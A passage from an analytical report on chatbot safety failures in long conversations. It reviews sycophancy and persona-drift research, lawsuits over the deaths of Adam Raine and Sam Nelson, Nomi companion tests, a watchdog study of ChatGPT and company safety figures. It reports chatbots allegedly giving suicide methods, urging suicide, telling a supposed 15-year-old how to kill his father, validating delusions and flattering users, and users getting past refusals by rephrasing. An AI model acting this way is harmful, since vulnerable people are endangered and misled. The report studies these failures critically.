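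The long conversations run by Salmani and Lewis are harder to explain by drift. Their simulated users' messages became safer while the models' replies kept getting worse. Lu and colleagues found that a model's character depends mostly on the latest message, so plain follow-up questions should, if anything, have kept the models close to the assistant character. The two results are compatible if a model can give harmful help while still sounding like a helpful assistant. In that case, its earlier concessions explain the decline better than a change of character does.

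Copying earlier behaviour can't be the whole explanation either. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm less when the history was longer, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Chandra and colleagues' feedback loop can't explain that result, because the user's messages in a replay are fixed. In the replays by Nicholls and colleagues, more history made two models safer. Earlier text can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on its training.

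### What to expect from uncensored models

Lu, Geng, Ibrahim and their colleagues ran their experiments on censored models, so any conclusion about uncensored ones is an inference. An uncensored model has no refusals to erode, so its compliance should start high, and a long conversation should add little to it. Encouragement and failure to discourage could still get worse, because the mechanisms behind them don't seem to depend on refusals.

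Character drift is the clearest case. Lu and colleagues found that the main differences between roles were almost the same in Gemma's base model, which had no refusal training, as in the finished model. When they pushed models towards the assistant character, the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing. An uncensored model may therefore keep some of the assistant character's good influence at the start of a conversation and lose it as the user becomes more distressed. A model trained for dark role-play might start so far from the assistant character that it has little of that influence to begin with.

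Sycophancy probably also survives the removal of refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues changed how much models agreed with users without changing how often they refused, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate. They didn't test whether removing refusals affects sycophancy, and it might make a model more agreeable. An uncensored model would also concede sooner, which would give it more of its own harmful text to build on. Even if its sycophancy stayed constant, the feedback loop could strengthen a user's belief over time.

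Researchers could test this inference by running a replay test on an open-weight model and its uncensored version at several conversation lengths. They should score each reply for compliance, encouragement and discouragement, and record its position on the Assistant Axis after checking that the axis still separates the roles in the uncensored version. If the inference is right, the uncensored version's compliance will stay roughly flat as conversations get longer, while its encouragement rises or its discouragement falls. If all three stay flat, and encouragement wasn't already near its maximum at the start, the inference is wrong.

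Two changes to the replay would help identify the cause. Researchers could replace the model's earlier concessions with careful replies and keep the user's messages the same. If the last reply improved, the earlier concessions had been influencing it. Researchers could also apply activation capping to the uncensored version. If it then encouraged harm less late in the conversation, character drift was probably part of the cause.

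## Reported cases and developers' own figures

Some of the best-known evidence comes from people who used ordinary chatbots, often for months, and several of them died. News stories about them mix allegations, chat transcripts and official findings, which differ greatly in strength. An allegation is one side's account, and a released transcript may be incomplete. A finding is what a court or regulator concludes after weighing the evidence. The cases below consist mostly of allegations and transcripts.

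### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they make seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and demand a jury trial.

Adam had a paid ChatGPT subscription and used GPT-4o, a censored model in a product that also referred people to helplines. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports his parents' allegation that he began telling the chatbot about his mental health in November, started talking about suicide in January and first attempted it in March. The period lasted about five months.

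The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son Adam and helped him write a suicide note. If so, it complied with harmful requests. Their lawsuit also describes a worse exchange, in which Adam hadn't asked for harmful help. He allegedly wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you," steering him away from the people who could have saved him.

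On another occasion, he told the chatbot that his mother hadn't noticed the signs of a suicide attempt. It allegedly replied that this "really sucks", then compared the experience to disappearing without anyone even blinking. The first part validates a feeling and might be a decent way to begin, but the comparison makes a hopeless belief sound true.

His parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the chats were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement before safety (Fortune, 2025). They say OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

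OpenAI answered in court in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows it didn't cause his death. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Metz, reporting for Bloomberg, quotes him objecting to the argument that Adam broke the terms of service, since in Edelson's view Adam used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

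Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline one day and help with a suicide note the next. In the replays of real chat logs, discouraging harm and facilitating it were not reliably correlated. The figure of 100 referrals is hard to interpret without the number of messages that called for one. ChatGPT nearly always responded properly if there were 120 such messages, but usually didn't if there were 2,000. The timing of the referrals matters too. If they mostly stopped after January, that would support the idea that a long relationship wore down the safeguards, whereas a steady rate until April would count against it.

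On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco ordered that the Raine case and similar suits against OpenAI be coordinated under one judge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists suits from San Francisco and Los Angeles. Murphy paused the suits until a trial judge took over. His order was purely procedural, and no court had yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

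### Sam Nelson's questions about drugs

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave SFGATE 18 months of his ChatGPT logs. The record is unusually long, but it comes from one side of what is now a lawsuit.

In the logs from 19 November 2023, Sam asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug sold openly in shops, he should take, and explained that he was trying not to overdose. ChatGPT refused within seconds and told him to see a health professional. Sam replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page.

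Over the next year and a half he kept returning to ChatGPT. When it warned him that a combination of drugs was unsafe, he asked again in milder terms, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station. In May 2025 he told his mother that his exchanges with the chatbot had led to an addiction to drugs and alcohol. She took him to a clinic, where staff drew up a treatment plan, and he died the next day. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said its rules forbid ChatGPT from giving detailed guidance on using illegal drugs.

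His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 12 May 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, they allege that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT recommended a sedative for nausea brought on by kratom and didn't warn him of the risk. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026) says the combination ChatGPT allegedly advised also included alcohol, but it is an AI-generated summary of the case. If the allegation is true, the final advice was less an encouragement to take drugs than bad medical advice for someone already taking them.

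Sam's case began with a refusal and allegedly ended with fatal advice, but a newer model or milder wording could explain the change, rather than the length of any one conversation. He had many separate chats over those 18 months. His first refusal can't have come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and he had learned to rephrase his questions. Asking about drugs for a year and a half also gave him many chances to receive a bad answer.

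The first refusal didn't obviously protect him either, because he had asked how to avoid an overdose and got no answer. Virdi, in *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice*, discusses the case as a problem for harm reduction, the practice of reducing the dangers to people who use drugs. A harm-reduction counsellor can see when someone is getting worse and intervene. A chatbot that answers each question separately may give fairly careful information every time and still miss that the person is becoming addicted.

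### Nomi, a companion app sold as uncensored

Nomi is an app for designing an AI companion, such as a girlfriend or a friend. Its maker, Glimpse AI, has said that AI must remain "unfiltered and uncensored" to live up to its potential. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, quotes this statement and the company's terms of service, which limit its liability for harm to 100 US dollars. Google's app store rated Nomi as suitable for users aged 12 and over.

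Guo (2025), in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, reports the case of Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster who deliberately pushes chatbots into absurd situations and was never at risk. After five months with a companion chatbot called Erin, he told it a story in which it had died and was speaking to him from the afterlife. When he said he wanted to be where Erin was, the chatbot agreed that he should. He made clear that this meant killing himself, and it told him how. When he then said his courage was failing and asked for encouragement, it directly told him to do it.

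He wondered whether the long, ridiculous story had caused this, so he started again with a new companion on its default settings. It suggested suicide methods within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets companions write first, and by the next day the new companion had sent him two messages. In one it supported his decision to kill himself, and in the other it told him he was brave and shouldn't have second thoughts. He had raised the subject of suicide but hadn't asked for either message, so they are a clearer example of encouragement than anything Erin wrote.

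Nowatzki asked the company to stop its companions whenever suicide came up, or at least to attach a helpline number. A support worker replied that the company didn't want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". This is close to the idea that the model has its own judgement, which little evidence supports. Nowatzki called the chatbot a "yes-and machine" that says "great" to everything, which describes what he recorded much better.

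A company representative gave Guo a better defence, writing that blocking certain words and refusing all sensitive subjects can also do serious harm, and that the company trains its AI to listen and to care about the user. The point about refusals is reasonable, because a person who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts may feel worse if the app shuts down. But it only justifies letting a companion discuss suicide, not recommend it.

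Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later asked Glimpse AI and three similar companies how they protected children between July and September 2025. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Nomi had seven staff, none of them dedicated to safety. It didn't direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages, and for half of its models, including the one it had developed itself, it didn't check users' messages for self-harm at all. The report gives two figures for the share of models whose replies weren't checked for self-harm, 17% in the main text and 83% in the description of a chart. These percentages fit a total of six models, so the number without a check was probably either one or five.

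The company has since given every companion a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm, the kind of restriction its support worker didn't want. eSafety relied on the companies' answers and didn't test the apps, so its report doesn't show whether the instruction works.

It's unclear whether Nomi runs on an uncensored model in the sense used here, and the word may describe the company's attitude better than its software. Two thirds of its models were commercial ones used as their developers released them, which would usually keep their refusal training, and the company said it held back models that failed its tests for self-harm. But eSafety doesn't identify the model that writes the chats.

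### Two cases of violence

A second report about Nomi concerns violence. Samuel McCarthy, an Australian IT worker, set up a companion with an interest in violence and weapons, then posed as a 15-year-old boy to see how the app protected children. The ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025) first reported the story in September. In a copy that fijivillage published, McCarthy says he wrote that he hated his father and sometimes wanted to kill him, and that the companion immediately agreed they should. After he told it that this was real life and that his father was asleep upstairs, it told him how to carry out the killing. The AI Incident Database's *Samuel McCarthy* adds that it allegedly urged him to film the killing, and that it engaged in sexual role-play with him.

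RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025) reports that McCarthy recorded the conversation and that a law lecturer, Henry Fraser, has seen the whole transcript, so the evidence of what the companion wrote is fairly strong. McCarthy had chosen the violent personality himself, so the test can't show how a companion on ordinary settings would respond. Still, liking violence as a character trait is very different from telling a child to kill a parent, and he had made clear that he wasn't playing. There was no victim, so a court has no death to examine. eSafety sent its questions to Nomi less than four weeks later, but says its choice of companies didn't reflect its level of concern about them.

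In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 after long-running delusions that she was spying on him, according to two lawsuits against OpenAI. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated that belief, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. A bank acting for his mother's estate has brought a separate case in a state court. A chatbot that validates such a delusion can make violence more likely without proposing or even mentioning it.

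In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because the state cases wouldn't resolve all of the estate's claims. He didn't rule on what ChatGPT wrote or whether it contributed to the deaths.

### Harmful answers within minutes

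Nowatzki's second companion and McCarthy's both gave their most harmful responses almost immediately, so harm doesn't require a long conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this more systematically with ChatGPT for *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025. Its researchers registered accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds. One was depressed and suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. From each account, the researchers sent 20 prepared prompts and some improvised follow-ups in a session of up to two hours.

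ChatGPT gave its first harmful answers about self-harm and about getting drunk within two minutes of registration, and its first about eating after 20 minutes. When it refused, a simple excuse for asking was enough to get an answer. The most serious answers came later, with a suicide plan after 65 minutes and farewell notes after 72. The researchers were working through a list, so these times depend on when they got to each question and do not show that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

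They also sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface and labelled the replies by hand. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. This part of the test repeated individual prompts, so a long conversation can't account for the result.

The 53% is a rate for questions the group chose because they were dangerous, not for teenagers in general. The group counted a reply as harmful if it might lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even when it came with a warning. Two Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the test chats. In *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), they write that ChatGPT usually warned against the risky behaviour but then gave a detailed plan anyway. It also often mentioned a crisis line.

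Most of this is compliance, because the researchers asked for the harmful material. The best evidence of encouragement is that 297 of the 638 harmful replies, or 47%, ended by offering something more. Some offers were fairly mild, like a playlist for a party with drugs, but others were to help a post glorifying self-harm reach more people. The Center says only some of the 297 encouraged the user to go further into a harmful subject.

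OpenAI responded that some conversations start out harmless and shift into sensitive territory. That is true, but the Center had found a different problem. Within two minutes, the model gave a self-declared 13-year-old a plan for getting drunk, with no gradual shift in the conversation.

### What cases cannot establish

These cases don't show how often chatbots contribute to harm. The Associated Press cites an estimate that about 800 million people were using ChatGPT by mid-2025. Among that many people, some will die by suicide or overdose in any given month, and some of those will have discussed it with ChatGPT, regardless of what it told them. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and conversations in which it responded well rarely make the news. Lawyers also choose the most damaging passages.

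eSafety's report contains one of the few figures that at least resembles a rate of encouragement. In 2026 the regulator surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, and 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Among these, 3% said that an AI had at some point suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, and 4% said the same about something that might upset or hurt someone else. In a sample this size, that is only about 46 and 62 children. The questions are also broad enough to cover both skipping dinner and suicide, and they count children rather than conversations.

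Individual cases can't establish causes either, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI is right that Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts matter, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, since someone already at risk may be especially susceptible to encouragement. Sam Nelson was asking about drugs before ChatGPT told him anything useful, so the chatbot didn't create his interest, but it may have made him more confident. A jury could reasonably reach a verdict in either case, but that verdict would apply to only one person.

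The tests by Nowatzki and McCarthy avoid this problem because they are only meant to show what a chatbot will write. They can't show how its replies would affect someone who means what they say.

### What weeks of conversation do to users

A randomised trial could show whether chatbots cause harm, but nobody can ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much safer test of how a chatbot's warmth affects ordinary adults over a month.

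They used Llama-3.1-70B, a censored model, and adjusted its internal activity as it wrote:

h ← h + λv

Here h is the model's activations, v is a direction that makes it seek a relationship with the user, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 the model claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a version with or without memory of earlier chats. These participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation each.

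People liked the warm versions less as time went on. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. But people were 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than it did with the cold versions. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future.

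Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder about leaving it, a pattern the team compares to the beginnings of dependence. Warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones, an increase of about four percentage points. Combining a warm chatbot with emotional conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people, or about nine points. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats made little difference to most results.

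Warmth had no detectable effect on people's mental health or loneliness. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political conversations may have caused this difference by doing some good, since the emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

This is decent evidence for one way that long use might add to the danger. If a warm chatbot makes people want to come back, they will have more conversations in which it could fail. Moore and colleagues could only show that romantic messages and long chats occur together, whereas the researchers in this trial controlled how warm the chatbot was. The evidence about the amount of use is weaker, because they didn't randomly assign participants to one conversation or a month of them. The participants were also a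 general sample under continuous monitoring. The trial didn't test whether the model's safeguards weakened, and it can't show what would happen to somebody in Adam Raine's position.

### OpenAI's claims about long conversations

The day after the Raines sued, OpenAI told Gizmodo that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, "where parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The quoted phrase is misleading, since the model's weights don't change during a conversation. But the admission is credible, because OpenAI had good reason not to make it while being sued. The company gave no figures for how much the safeguards weakened or after how long.

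In May 2026, two days after Sam Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, which describes an update that trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up gradually. OpenAI reports that "safe-response performance" in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before or after the update, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the rate started at 40%, for example, a relative gain of 50% would raise it to 60%, while a gain of 50 points would raise it to 90%.

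The figures limit how good ChatGPT could have been beforehand, because no rate can exceed 100%. If the gain is relative, the starting rate was at most 66.7%, since 1.5 times any higher rate would be more than 100%.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting rate if it is in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
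| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86.2% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 71.9% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 65.8% | 48% |

On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long tests about suicide and self-harm. It may still fail many of them. If it had passed 30% before, for example, a relative gain of 50% would raise that to only 45%. A third reading is that failures fell by half, which could be true whatever the starting rate, but that would be an odd way to describe a change in safe responses. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so none of these rates would apply to ordinary conversations.

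The rows for several conversations concern danger that emerges across separate chats, and Sam Nelson used ChatGPT across separate chats. A second model now writes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT reads them when they seem relevant. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy, though OpenAI doesn't say who or what did the scoring. The accuracy score suggests that some notes contain mistakes, which might lead ChatGPT to treat a user as suicidal when they aren't.

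The approach is sensible because Nicholls and colleagues found that two models became safer when they were given more of a troubled conversation, and OpenAI is trying to get the same benefit on purpose. But the update covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions and doesn't mention drugs.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published actual rates in December 2025. It tested its models without the standing instructions Claude normally receives in the public app, to measure the models' own tendencies. The first three rows below give the share of cases about suicide and self-harm that Claude handled appropriately. The last row gives the share of replayed conversations in which it stopped being sycophantic.

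| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Conversations of several turns | 86% | 78% | not given | 56% |
| Replayed real conversations | 91% | 73% | not given | 36% |
| Replayed conversations, sycophancy | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | not given |

On single messages, the best and worst models score only 2.1 points apart. Over several turns, Opus 4.5 scores 30 points higher than Opus 4.1. Testing only first replies would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

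The rates could be lower over several turns even if Claude doesn't get worse as a conversation continues. If Opus 4.5 had a constant, independent 1.4% chance of handling each message badly, and one bad reply made the whole conversation a failure, the rate would fall to 86% after about 11 replies. The same calculation gives about 19 replies for Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't say how many turns the conversations had. The longer test is also stricter, since Claude can fail it by being overbearing or refusing too much.

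The third row comes from a replay test, in which Anthropic had its newer models continue real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations, and the older Claude models in them had sometimes responded badly. Like the other replays, this one measures how well a model recovers from a bad start. Opus 4.5 did better on these conversations than on the invented ones, although Anthropic describes the replays as harder.

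The sycophancy results are much worse, with Opus 4.5 correcting course in only 10% of replayed conversations. But in another Anthropic test, where one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges, all three new models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but testers sometimes found this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. The results probably also differ because the two tests measure different abilities. A model that seldom starts flattering someone may still often fail to stop once flattery is in the conversation.

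### What the companies' tests leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote their own test cases, ran the tests themselves and decided what counted as a good answer. Outsiders can't check the results without the conversations, but Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its automated test for sycophancy, which anyone can run on any model.

Independent assessments of Claude have been less favorable. Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, says Claude offers crisis resources when users signal self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but still advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support. It concludes that Claude often fails to judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to real help. Anthropic restricts the app to adults, so this assessment partly concerns a use the company doesn't allow. In *DelusionEval*, the later Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged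 self-harm in just under half of its replies, compared with Anthropic's figure of 91% for Opus 4.5 on replayed conversations. The two tests used different people's chats and scored them differently, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much a result can depend on who designs the test.

The companies could measure the effect of conversation length far better than anyone else because they have hundreds of millions of real conversations. They could publish the share of replies that fail at the tenth, hundredth and thousandth message, separately for self-harm, drugs and violence. They could also report the risk of a first failure among conversations that had no earlier failure. OpenAI's percentages and Anthropic's averages don't include these figures, and neither company gives a separate result for drugs.

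Smaller companies often have no figures to publish. eSafety asked the four companion services for the error rates of their safety tools. Nomi said it no longer recorded them for some tools and didn't know them for others, and Chub AI had none. Chub AI ran entirely on models that other people had retrained and shared publicly, and it used no tools to check their replies for self-harm. Some of those models may well have been uncensored, but eSafety doesn't say how many. Chub AI withdrew from Australia instead of making changes there.
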